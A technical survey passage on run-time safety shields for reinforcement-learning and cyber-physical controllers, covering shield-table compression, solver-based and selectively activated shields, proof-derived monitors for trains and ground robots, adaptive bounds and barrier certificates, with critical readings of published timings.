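In 2020, Könighofer and colleagues listed "significant delays at run-time" from lookups in a huge database among the drawbacks of offline shields. They give no figure for the delay in their abstract. In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, they mention only computing time and memory as drawbacks, although they still call the lookups costly in the introduction.

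Based on measurements by Heck and colleagues, tables that fit in memory are unlikely to cause significant delays. The slowest shield in their tests took a few milliseconds per query, while the online model checks in SNAKE sometimes took minutes.

The largest model in these tests had 87,000 states, though, and a shield for a realistic task may need billions. In a grid table, a program finds the right entry by subtracting an offset and dividing by the cell width in each dimension, then combining the results into an address. The number of operations depends on the number of dimensions, not the number of cells. But the table's size limits where it can be stored. A read from main memory typically takes around 100 nanoseconds, and a read from a solid-state drive around 100 microseconds. A program could therefore look up an entry within a millisecond even in a 1 TB table on a local drive. A database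 on a remote server could be much slower, and a small embedded controller may have no room for a drive. For most offline shields, computing and storing the table is harder than looking up an entry quickly.

### Making the table smaller

Neighboring cells often allow the same actions, so a program can merge them. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm that expands one cell into a larger box, one dimension at a time. The box may grow only while all its cells allow the same actions, it overlaps no finished box, and what remains of any other box it cuts into is still a single box. This produces a decision tree whose branches test conditions such as whether the speed is below 4, and whose leaves list the allowed actions.

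| System | Time to compute the shield | Cells | Time to compress | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 53 s | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 21 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 1.5 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

The paper's main text does not name the processor. The ball's figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because half of the original cells describe a ball that has already stopped, and the algorithm can merge those easily. A balanced tree with 2,972 boxes would need about 12 comparisons per lookup, so compression may make each lookup slightly slower than direct access to an array.

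The tree allows the same actions as the grid, so compression leaves the guarantee unchanged. The guarantee's main weakness is still that Uppaal Coshy samples random outcomes from a simulator and may miss rare ones. None of the 10,000 test runs per model was unsafe, which puts the failure probability per run below about 0.05 percent with 99 percent confidence.

Sometimes the full grid is too large to compute, so compressing the finished table doesn't help. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by changing the coordinates before laying the grid. One of its examples is a satellite circling an obstacle. In ordinary x and y coordinates, the satellite's path cuts diagonally across the cells, so a coarse grid can make a harmless orbit look as if it might hit the obstacle. In polar coordinates (an angle and a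 distance from the center), the satellite stays in the same row of cells until it changes its orbit.

Switching to polar coordinates cut the satellite's grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the time to compute the shield from 161 seconds to 10. It also made the shield more permissive near the central obstacle. An agent trained under the polar shield scored 1.499 on the task, compared with 0.786 under the original shield and 1.123 without a shield.

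For the bouncing ball, the team replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air:

E = mgp + ½mv²

where m is the mass, g the gravitational acceleration, p the height and v the velocity. The grid shrank from 520,000 cells to 650, and as a decision tree the shield went from 940 nodes to 49. Brorholt and colleagues report that the computing time fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds, a factor of almost 900. In the 2023 paper, however, 19 minutes was the time for 3.6 million cells, and a grid of 900,000 took 2 minutes and 14 seconds. The speedup over a 520,000-cell grid was therefore probably closer to a hundredfold.

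At run time, the program needs only a few arithmetic operations to convert the current state to the new coordinates before the lookup. The paper proves that a shield safe in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones, provided the program has found every cell an action can lead to. The main difficulty is choosing the coordinates. The satellite and the ball each have a known quantity that stays constant. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the team knew of no useful one, so they fitted a curve to a rough estimate of the boundary between safe and unsafe states. This reduced the grid only from 900 cells to 400.

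Compressing a table into a neural network saves memory but weakens the guarantee. The ACAS X family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems uses tables of scores, computed offline from an MDP, to choose advice such as "climb" or "turn left". For ACAS Xu, the version for drones, the tables took up about two gigabytes, too much for many certified flight computers. Neural networks trained to reproduce the scores need only a few megabytes. But a network only approximates its table, so it can give different advice in some states even if it matches the table at every training point. Any property proved for the table therefore has to be proved again for the network. Researchers have done this for some properties of the ACAS Xu networks, using solvers built for the purpose.

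### Several small tables in place of a large one

Tables grow fastest when several agents share an environment. If each of three cars has 1,000 possible states, a joint table needs a billion entries. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling use assume-guarantee reasoning to compute a separate shield for each agent. Suppose the cars drive in a line and the first car's shield guarantees that the car never brakes harder than a certain limit. The second car's shield can assume this and guarantee the same to the third. If each car only needs to consider itself and the car in front, no table exceeds a million entries.

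Engineers must supply these guarantees themselves, and a poor choice can make a shield too strict or impossible to compute. The method also needs an order among the agents, because each may rely only on guarantees from those before it. It therefore doesn't suit agents that depend on each other's behavior, such as two cars meeting at a crossing. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead searches over combinations of local requirements that together imply the overall safety requirement. The agents then learn which of these certified combinations performs best.

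*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that cannot see the whole state. A shield for such an agent has to account for every state consistent with the agent's observations, which adds to the computation. The paper splits the model into smaller parts that share information about their states and actions, so that several processors can compute the parts of the shield in parallel.

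## Solver-based shields for continuous states, and running them only where needed

A grid table is infeasible for a robot with two dozen sensor readings, since even ten intervals per reading would give 10^24 cells. A shield can instead keep the safety requirement as a set of formulas over real numbers. Using these formulas to monitor proposed actions takes very little time. If an action fails the check, the shield has to find another that satisfies all the formulas at once, which is slower and may require a call to a solver.

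### Why a replacement takes a search

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a shield for a simulated robot that has to cross unknown terrain. A laser scanner gives the robot 23 distances to nearby obstacles. At each step, the robot turns by some angle and then moves straight ahead. One rule is that the move must be shorter than the distance to any obstacle in the robot's path after the turn. The turn changes which obstacles lie ahead, and therefore the longest permitted move, so the shield can't correct the angle and the distance separately.

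The shield's choice among safe actions also matters. Kim and colleagues took a well-trained agent and hid the laser readings from it. Without a shield, it reached its target in 22 percent of runs and hit something in the other 78 percent. With a shield that returned any safe action, it reached the target in 47 percent. With a shield that chose the safe turn closest to the one the agent had proposed, it reached the target in 69 percent. For agents with working sensors, picking the closest turn added at most two percentage points.

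### Rules that combine time and arithmetic

Engineers often write shield specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of steps, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Classical LTL builds these statements only from yes-or-no facts. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) build shields from an extended version that replaces those facts with numerical comparisons such as y ≤ x.

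In their running example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step, and the agent answers with a whole number y. Two rules always apply:

- If x < 10, then y > 9 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x at the same step.

Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four answers are fine. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The agent's 11 breaks the second rule, and the shield can only replace it with 10.

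Most of the work happens offline. The program replaces the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x with yes-or-no variables, and works out which combinations of values the agent can bring about for each x. This sorts the infinitely many inputs into three classes: 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more. (The number 9 has its own class because no whole number is both greater than 9 and at most 9, which makes one combination impossible.) A standard synthesis tool for yes-or-no specifications can then build a controller that reacts correctly to every sequence of classes.

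At run time, the shield first determines the class of the input. The controller, which stores whether the last input was below 10, then returns the combination of yes-or-no answers that y must produce. If the agent's y produces that combination, the shield lets y through. Otherwise, the shield passes the matching constraints to the SMT solver Z3, which finds a value of y that satisfies them. At the fifth step, the constraints are y > 9 and y ≤ 10.

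Because the controller picks one combination per step, it can reject safe answers. If it required y > 9 at the first step, the shield would replace the agent's 6, although the rules allow any number up to 15. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore describe a second version that stores all the combinations from which the system can stay safe. This version interferes less but takes longer to compute.

The solver can also look for the safe value closest to the agent's proposal. A closest value always exists for whole numbers, but it may not for real numbers. If the agent proposes 4 and the rule is y > 5, then 5.1 is safe, but 5.01 is closer, and there is always a closer one. The distance from the proposal can get as near to 1 as we like without reaching it. In such cases, the shield accepts any safe value whose distance is within a small tolerance of that limit.

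### Making sure that a safe answer exists

A solver can't produce an output if the constraints have no solution. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen when a shield is built without accounting for what its yes-or-no variables stand for. In one example, a car engine's air-fuel ratio may deviate from a reference value by less than 0.2 in one mode and less than 0.02 in another. A shield that treats the two limits as unrelated variables may require a deviation that is below 0.02 but not below 0.2, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues search for such combinations offline and remove them before computing the shield. They also remove impossible inputs, such as time running backward, so that the shield doesn't have to handle them.

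A specification is satisfiable if some sequence of inputs and outputs fulfills it. It is realizable if the system can choose outputs that fulfill it whatever inputs arrive. A shield needs this stronger property. Kim and colleagues call a shield "proper" if it can return a safe action for every observation and every history it may have recorded.

Testing can easily miss that a specification is unrealizable. Kim and colleagues kept their robot from going back and forth by adding a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. A robot hemmed in by obstacles has few safe actions, and a long memory may rule out all of them. With a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out of options in 336 of 500 test episodes when the possible actions were divided coarsely, and in none when they were divided most finely. But the offline check found that the finest version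 was unrealizable too. Zero failures in 500 episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The check can also be too strict, because it covers states the shielded robot may never reach. It may never finish if the rules can refer to a variable's exact value at an earlier step. Kim and colleagues avoid this by computing the relevant part of the next state from the current state and the action. If a robot on a line is at position x and takes action a, its next position is x + a, so a rule about the next position becomes a rule about x and a. This works only where the robot's own movements are predictable.

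A realizable specification can still leave out dangers. The blind agent with the full shield hit obstacles in about 1 percent of runs, because some obstacles fell between two laser beams.

### Microseconds per correction

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid most solver calls with a two-stage design. When the shield has to correct a signal, it first extrapolates from recent values and tests whether the result satisfies the constraints. It calls the solver only if that test fails. To keep the signal smooth, the solver looks for a permitted value close to the average of the last few values. For the engine, deviations of −0.19 and 0 may both be allowed, but a sudden jump between them could disrupt other components.

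The table compares the two methods on the same 13 specifications, taken from engines, cars, drones, insulin dosing and other control problems. Each range covers the figures for the individual specifications.

| Shield | What the clock covered | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | yes-or-no step, no correction needed | 0.18–0.8 µs |
| Wu and colleagues | correction by extrapolation | 164–318 µs |
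| Wu and colleagues | correction by solver | 165–432 µs |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | yes-or-no step | 0.14–0.29 µs |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | any safe value | 106–214 µs |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | closest safe value | 105–212 µs |

Wu and colleagues used a 3.1 GHz Intel i5 processor with 8 GB of memory. The main text of the other paper doesn't specify the hardware. Neither paper says whether its figures are means or maxima. Wu and colleagues write that the response time is always bounded, but they support this with measurements, not a proof.

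Finding a replacement took several hundred times as long as finding that none was needed. Extrapolation cut the time by only about 10 percent on average and was slower than the solver in 4 of the 13 cases, probably because the program also used Z3 to test the extrapolated value. Asking for the closest safe value added only about 9 percent to the mean time of 157 µs.

Rodríguez and colleagues report that their method is more than three times as fast as the older one, taking 0.157 ms rather than 0.557 ms. But their figures for the older method match, apart from rounding, the sums of the extrapolation and solver times that Wu and colleagues published, so the two methods were probably timed on different computers. These sums also apply only to steps where extrapolation fails, and are too high even for those if the published solver times already include the failed attempt.

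At 0.2 ms per correction, a solver would fit easily into a 10 ms control cycle. But the specifications Wu and colleagues tested were small, with at most six constraints to solve at run time. Kim and colleagues, whose rules cover 23 laser beams and a memory of past actions, list real-time computation as an open problem and give no times per step. Their program stops searching for the closest safe action after a time limit and then uses the solver to find any safe action, but that second search has no time limit of its own.

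### Running the shield only in risky regions

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of shield calls in two simulated navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent with four distance sensors crosses a small map with walls. In Mapless Navigation, a robot with seven laser beams heads for a target in an unknown arena. The team trained more than 250 neural networks for each task and kept the best five.

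The five Particle World networks reached their targets in about 95 percent of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a neural network verifier still found inputs that would make each one drive into a wall. A solver-based shield prevented all collisions but made the runs take 31 to 40 times as long, even though it changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions.

The team addressed this by finding out in advance where the network doesn't need the shield. In Particle World, the network chooses a direction and outputs a number that the simulator multiplies by 0.055 to get the length of the step. An output of 0.8 for "up" gives a step of 0.044, which is unsafe if the obstacle above is 0.03 away. For a given region of inputs, the verifier checks whether any input in it makes the network choose a step longer than the free distance in that direction. If none does, the shield can stay off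 throughout the region.

The offline procedure starts with ε-ProVe, a program that repeatedly splits the space of inputs and tests random points in each part. It labels a region safe if it finds no violation there. Random testing can miss violations, so the verifier Marabou then either proves each of these regions safe or finds a counterexample. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 unsafe regions on average. Searching them all at every step would slow the agent down, so a clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger regions. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, on which the shield runs unnecessarily, but they never leave out an unsafe input.

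At run time, the program checks whether the current input lies in one of the merged regions and runs the shield only if it does. Corsi and colleagues measured the following average computing times on a commercial laptop, as multiples of the time without a shield.

| Task and network | Shield always on | Share of steps with selective shield on | Selective shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World 12 | 40.0× | 28.6% | 14.1× |
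| Particle World 66 | 32.5× | 32.4% | 13.1× |
| Particle World 239 | 36.3× | 44.5% | 21.5× |
| Particle World 251 | 31.1× | 37.6% | 13.2× |
| Particle World 258 | 35.5× | 33.8% | 13.9× |
| Mapless Navigation 104 | 4.8× | 61.7% | 3.6× |
| Mapless Navigation 225 | 4.4× | 53.1% | 3.5× |
| Mapless Navigation 239 | 4.5× | 2.1% | 1.8× |
| Mapless Navigation 243 | 4.5× | 1.3% | 1.6× |
| Mapless Navigation 310 | 4.6× | 3.4% | 1.5× |

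The benefit depends heavily on the network. In Mapless Navigation, three of the five networks almost never entered an unsafe region, while the other two spent more than half their time in one. Even in Particle World, the selective shield ran three to eight times as often as the full shield had corrected an action. A region counts as unsafe if it contains a single bad input, and clustering adds safe inputs, so a more exact map of the dangerous inputs could save more time, though it would also take longer to search.

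For Particle World, verification took 1.44 to 2.26 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors. Splitting the inputs took four to eight minutes, clustering took 12 seconds to about four minutes, and building the shield took less than three seconds. The shield would work with any network because it depends only on the specification, but the map of safe regions is specific to one network, so developers have to repeat the verification whenever they retrain it.

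### When selective activation pays

A selective shield replaces some of the shield's running time with the time needed to search the list of regions:

time saved per step = (1 − a) × S − R

Here a is the share of steps on which the shield runs, S is the time for one run of the shield, and R is the time to check the regions. The table allows a rough estimate of R. For network 12 in Particle World, S is about 39 times as long as the network's own computation. Running the shield on 28.6 percent of steps should therefore give a total of about 12.2, and the measured total was 14.1. The difference of about 1.9 is mostly R. For the other Particle World networks, the same calculation gives values between about 1 and 5. (It assumes that runs with the two shields are equally long, which is only approximately true.)

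If the shield were fast enough, selective activation would take more time than leaving the shield on. For example, if the shield for network 12 took only twice as long as the network, selective activation would save about 1.4 units per step but add 1.9.

The factors in Particle World are large partly because the network computes so little. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and needs only 448 multiplications per decision. With a much larger network, the same shield would take up only a small share of each step, and reducing that share would rarely be worth hours of cluster time. The paper gives no absolute times.

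The size of the specification also affects the factors. Corsi and colleagues encoded 1,000 formulas for each task. They note that this number affects the absolute overhead but not the relative gain. This is true only as long as the region check takes much less time than the shield. The basic collision rule in Particle World doesn't need a solver, because a monitor could compare the step with the free distance and shorten the step if necessary.

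The team skipped formal verification in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the regions where the shield stays off there are only probably safe. The low factors of 1.5 to 1.8 therefore come with a weaker guarantee than the Particle World figures. The Mapless Navigation network has 64 hidden neurons instead of 32. Each can be on or off, so the number of on-off patterns a verifier may have to consider rises from about 4 billion to 18 billion billion, although in practice it can rule out most of them together. Obstacles can also slip between the robot's laser beams, which are 30 degrees apart. In their verification queries, the team typically counted a violation only if the network preferred the wrong action by a certain margin, so a violation by a smaller margin could go unnoticed even in a region proved safe.

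The method originally had another step after clustering, in which a solver compressed the list of regions into a shorter formula that was meant to be faster to check. The compression took 22 to 44 seconds offline, but checking the formula at run time was slightly slower than going through the list. Corsi and colleagues left this step out of their overhead measurements.

### A quadruped that takes orders in English

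A shield can also avoid solver calls at run time by computing the replacement rule in advance. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates commands such as "Trot slowly and turn left" into a 17-bit string (a bitvector) that encodes which feet touch the ground now and next, the gait, one of 16 speed levels, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances.

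The specification combines arithmetic on these fields with temporal logic. For example, the speed level must not exceed 3 on slippery ground, and the robot must not jump when its battery is low. A table covering every pair of action and surroundings would need 2^37 (about 137 billion) entries. The shield instead stores a small controller and functions that compute a safe action from the input. Z3 and the synthesis tool Strix construct both offline. At run time, the shield looks up its next state and, if it has to correct the command, evaluates the matching function.

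On four simulated robot models, this took an average of 0.08 to 0.11 ms per step, about half a percent of the 20 ms control cycle. The paper doesn't specify the hardware or report a worst-case time. The mean is not far below the 0.157 ms that Rodríguez and colleagues measured with a solver, although the mean includes steps without a correction. The more important advantage is that a lookup and a fixed function involve no search that could occasionally take much longer.

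Rodríguez and Sánchez report 3.2 to 3.9 ms per step for the language model and conclude that it takes two orders of magnitude longer than the shield, but their figures give a factor of about 38. The actual factor may be far larger, since a request to a hosted model of this kind usually takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. They may have averaged the time for one translation over many control steps, but the paper doesn't explain the reported times.

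In 480 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, the robot broke the safety rules 495 times when it followed human commands without a shield, and 560 times when a second language model gave the commands. With the shield, it never broke them. In a separate test with odd requests such as "Show us how nervous you are", the robot broke a rule on fewer than 0.1 percent of steps without the shield, but the shield changed about 7 percent of the actions, and the average speed level fell from 11 to 7. A shield sometimes has to act early to prevent a later violation, but a gap this wide suggests that it also blocked many harmless commands.

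## Proving once and filling in the values at run time

SafeTap avoids run-time search by computing its replacement rule in advance, but it works with a fixed list of 16 speed levels. Trains and cars move continuously, and their stopping distances depend on quantities, such as braking rate, that differ between vehicles. Engineers can cover all these cases at once with a theorem prover, a program that helps people build a proof and checks every step. They prove offline that a rule written in symbols is safe. At run time, the gate puts the measured values into the rule and does the arithmetic.

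### When a train may accelerate

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the method with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x and moves at speed v. At each decision it either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B, and the next decision follows at most T seconds later. The gate always permits braking. It permits acceleration only if

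x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after T seconds of acceleration. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop from its new speed, v + AT.

Suppose the train is at position 0 and moves at 20 m/s, with T = 0.5 s, A = 1 m/s² and B = 2 m/s². It covers 10.125 m in half a second of acceleration and reaches 20.5 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 105.06 m, so the left side is 115.19 m. The train may accelerate if the limit e is 120 m, but it has to brake if e is 110 m, in which case it stops after 100 m.

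With constants such as AT²/2 computed beforehand, the test takes three multiplications, four additions and a comparison. In the SNAKE experiments, the time for a check grew exponentially with the horizon. This test has no horizon, because it guarantees that the train can still stop however long it runs.

If the train decides only every two seconds, the left side of the formula rises from 115 m to 163 m, and the gate has to block acceleration much earlier.

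### Why one proof covers every train

Feng and colleagues describe the train in differential dynamic logic (dL), a language for systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. A model in dL is a program that contains differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. For the train, the equations say that position changes at rate v and speed at the chosen rate. The statement to prove has the form

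Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

The formula means that if the initial conditions hold, the system is safe after any number of rounds. In each round, the controller picks an action (Ctrl) and the physical system then moves for up to T seconds (Plant). The square brackets mean "after every possible run".

The proof covers an unlimited number of rounds by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. For the train, the invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train would stop in time if it braked now. While the train brakes, its stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as it moves forward, so the left side stays the same. While it accelerates, the left side grows, but the gate has already checked that it will be at most e after the full T seconds. Both actions therefore preserve the invariant, and because a stopping distance is never negative,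 x never exceeds e.

These steps require only that A, B and T are positive and that the train doesn't roll backward, so the proof covers every combination of values that meets these assumptions. For a train that brakes at only 1 m/s², engineers enter the new B without redoing the proof, and the left side in the example becomes 220 m.

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) use symbols in the same way for robots among moving obstacles. If engineers are unsure of a robot's acceleration or reaction time, they can enter a worse value than they expect. The models also leave many of the robot's decisions open, so one proof covers a family of controllers. A faster planning algorithm or a better sensor then doesn't necessarily require a new proof.

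*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes how KeYmaera X, the prover for dL, breaks a statement about motion into smaller ones until only real arithmetic is left, which it passes to Mathematica or the SMT solver Z3. Solving this arithmetic can take doubly exponential time, but it is all done offline. The part of KeYmaera X that must be correct for its proofs to be valid is under 2,000 lines of code, although users normally have to trust the external solvers too.

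### From the proof to running code

A proof about a model applies to a real train only if the train behaves like the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) introduced *ModelPlex*, a method that derives monitors from a proved model and proves that the monitors are correct. A controller monitor tests a proposed action before it takes effect, as the train's gate does. A model monitor compares successive measurements to test whether the physical system has moved in a way the model permits.

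Platzer illustrates this with a bouncing ball. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground, and under this assumption KeYmaera X can prove that the ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball bounces up more slowly than it fell, so it violates the monitors. In this case the ball is still safe, but the proof no longer applies to it.

The gate can replace a bad action before it takes effect, but it can detect a wrong model only from the effects. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a suitable fallback action keeps the system safe if it replaces a bad decision before that decision reaches the motors or brakes. When the physical system itself deviates from the model, their guarantee requires the fallback to start at the moment the deviation begins. Suppose wet rails cut the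 train's braking rate from 2 to 1.5 m/s². From 20 m/s, the train then needs 133 m to stop instead of 100 m, and detecting the weak braking doesn't shorten that distance. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add bounded sensor errors and disturbances such as wheel slip to the model, so that the proof covers them.

Another problem is that the formulas use exact real numbers, while processors round. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) is a chain of tools that extends the safety proof to the machine code. It uses interval arithmetic, which represents each number by a range that is certain to contain the exact value. If the range for the left side of the train's test is 119.9 to 120.1 m and the limit is 120 m, a sound test must reject the action. A compiler that has been proved correct then turns the monitor into code for common processors. The chain relies on three theorem provers, and the team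 tried out the monitors on commodity robot hardware.

### One proved model for many ground robots

That first test used a slow robot that drove in a straight line. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to vehicles that steer and accelerate. A planner gives the vehicle a series of waypoints, each with a path curvature and a range of permitted speeds. The vehicle must stay within a tolerance ε of the path, and its speed must be in the permitted range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The proof assumes that the waypoints are safe, so the planner must choose waypoints that avoid collisions.

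The test for the upper speed limit resembles the train's. It adds the distance covered before the next decision to the distance needed to slow down to the limit, and compares the sum with the distance to the waypoint. On a curve, the path along the inner edge is shorter than the planned one, so the test multiplies this sum by (1 + |k|ε)², where k is the curvature and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 m on a curve with a radius of 10 m, this adds 21 percent.

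Bohrer and colleagues proved that the vehicle always respects the limits and that it can always still reach the next waypoint. The second proof excludes models so strict that the vehicle gets stuck. A person had to guide the prover 279 times for the first proof and 589 times for the second, while the software carried out about 54,000 and 226,000 steps automatically. Most of the manual steps were simplifications that helped the software. Human insight mattered mainly for choosing the invariants and, in the second proof, quantities that shrink as the vehicle approaches its goal. The finished proofs rerun without help in 23 and 73 seconds on a 2.4 GHz Intel i7 with 16 GB of memory. These times are for offline proofs, and the team gives no time for a check at run time.

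The proved model leaves the tolerance, maximum delay, acceleration and braking rate as symbols, so engineers can generate a monitor for another vehicle by entering its values, as long as the vehicle moves roughly along lines and arcs. In the study, the same model covered several controllers on three tracks in the driving simulator AirSim. The team was still working on reusing the monitors on a physical robot.

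The controllers were a bang-bang controller, which only steers hard left or hard right, and three versions of a PD controller, which steers in proportion to the error and driving direction. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The table shows how often the model monitor failed, meaning the car's motion did not match the model, with a tolerance of 1 m.

| Track | Slowest PD | Fastest PD | Bang-bang | Human |
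|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 8.2% | 14% | 36.8% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 4.0% | 11% | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | 66% | 66% | did not finish | 48% |

Aggressive driving set off the monitors more often. On the tight turns, raising the speed from 3.95 to 4.69 m/s increased the controller monitor's failure rate from 1.0 to 4.7 percent. Elsewhere this monitor failed in about 1 percent of cases or less for all the automatic controllers, including on the track with medium turns, where the PD controllers' speeds ranged from 6.3 to 12.6 m/s.

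The car never violated the safety requirement. However, when the model monitor fails, the proof does not fully guarantee safety, and the system can only brake, which may not be enough. Bohrer and colleagues write that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. This is true for the PD controllers on the two slower tracks, but on the wide curves the monitor failed about two thirds of the time. The proof also assumes perfect sensors.

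### Bounds that tighten as the agent gathers data

Engineers who don't know a value can enter a cautious one, but this makes the gate strict. In one case study, Feng and colleagues consider a train whose brakes provide 4 m/s² on a hilly track where the slope can reduce this by up to 3 m/s². The gate must therefore use a braking value of only 1 m/s². At 30 m/s, it has to reserve 450 m for stopping, although 113 m would be enough on level ground.

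Their adaptive shield estimates the slope while the train runs. Suppose measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.5 m/s² at the current position, and the designers know that this value changes by at most 0.0025 m/s² per meter of track. Over the 450 m within which the train is certain to stop, the reduction can rise by 1.125 m/s², to 1.625 m/s². That leaves at least 2.375 m/s² of braking, and the distance to reserve falls to 189 m. The proof holds for every valid bound, so the shield only has to change a number in its formula. The framework also requires a proof that a tighter bound can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

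Because sensors are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designers set a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure they accept, and each update uses up part of it. When the budget is gone, the shield keeps its last general bounds and continues to guarantee safety. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the average of n measurements at the same place needs a safety margin of

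σz/√n

where z depends on the accepted error probability and is about 5.6 for one in 100 million. If σ is 1 m/s², a single measurement has a margin of 5.6 m/s², which is useless when the slope's effect is known to be at most 2.5. With 25 measurements, the margin is 1.1. Measurements from further away also need an allowance for the change in slope between there and the train.

The agent can learn when to use its budget and which measurements to combine, but it must make these choices without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the most favorable ones, and the error probability would no longer be correct. For the same reason, the shield never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle.

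Feng and colleagues tested the method in four case studies:

- A train goes up and down the same hill.
- A train has to adapt to a new track in each episode. The team tested this with irregular tracks and a precise sensor, and with smooth tracks and a noisy sensor.
- A robot with a lamp looks for a bridge across a river at night.
- An aircraft avoids an intruder that may or may not follow the rules of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

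The next table gives average scores after training (higher is better) and the average number of crashes during training without a shield. The fixed shield uses the same proof but never updates its bounds.

| Case study | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| New tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
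| New tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| River | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

The robot never crashed with either shield. With a fixed shield, it never crossed the river, because its estimate of the bridge's position was never certain enough. It learned to cross with an adaptive shield by approaching the river, switching on its lamp and following the bank until it saw the bridge.

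The aircraft can avoid a drastic maneuver if it has enough evidence that the intruder follows the rules. Two independent signals can provide this evidence, and each wrongly indicates a rule-following intruder once in 10,000 cases. The allowed error rate is one in 10 million per episode, so one signal is not enough. Both are wrong together only once in 100 million cases, which is within the limit.

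For the trains on new tracks, the best way to use the budget depended on the sensor. With the precise sensor, combining the available measurements at every step scored 9.6, and combining them every 20 steps scored 8.5. With the noisy sensor, the scores were 6.4 and 8.7. The learned strategy scored 9.1 with both sensors. Consistent with the theory, a large budget made the shield unsafe. With the noisy sensor, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes during training, while budgets of one in 100,000 or less led to none.

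The team measured the shield's running time in unoptimized Python on an Intel Xeon E5-2683 v3 with 126 GB of memory. The figures are means per simulation step over three training runs, and the paper gives no worst case. The third column is the difference between the first two.

| Case study | Whole shield | Updating the bounds | Checking and replacing the action | Share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
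| Same hill | 2.44 ms | 2.38 ms | 0.06 ms | 14.3% |
| New tracks | 0.38 ms | 0.32 ms | 0.06 ms | 2.5% |
| River | 0.53 ms | 0.48 ms | 0.05 ms | 3.8% |
| Aircraft | 1.02 ms | 0.79 ms | 0.23 ms | 7.2% |

Nearly all the time went into statistics. The check took well under a millisecond even in Python, and most of that was probably Python's overhead, since the formulas are short. The time for an update grows in proportion to the number of measurements it combines, so engineers can limit the delay by limiting that number. The percentages refer to training, when the computer also updates the agent's neural networks. Each step takes less time in a trained agent, so the shield's share would be larger.

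### Finding a certificate from a template

A person who understood braking came up with the train's invariant, but engineers can also have a program search for a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the system's state that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. In a system that moves in discrete steps, h must also never increase from one step to the next. In a continuous system, h must be falling wherever it equals zero. A system that starts with h at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state, because h would have to rise above zero.

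To find such a function, a program chooses a template, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and then looks for coefficients that meet the conditions. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two variables. At each step, x₁ becomes −0.01x₂ and x₂ becomes 0.01x₁. The system starts with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55. It is unsafe if x₁ is between 0.45 and 0.5 while x₂ is between 0.6 and 1.

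A simple template for this system is

h = x₁² + x₂² − c

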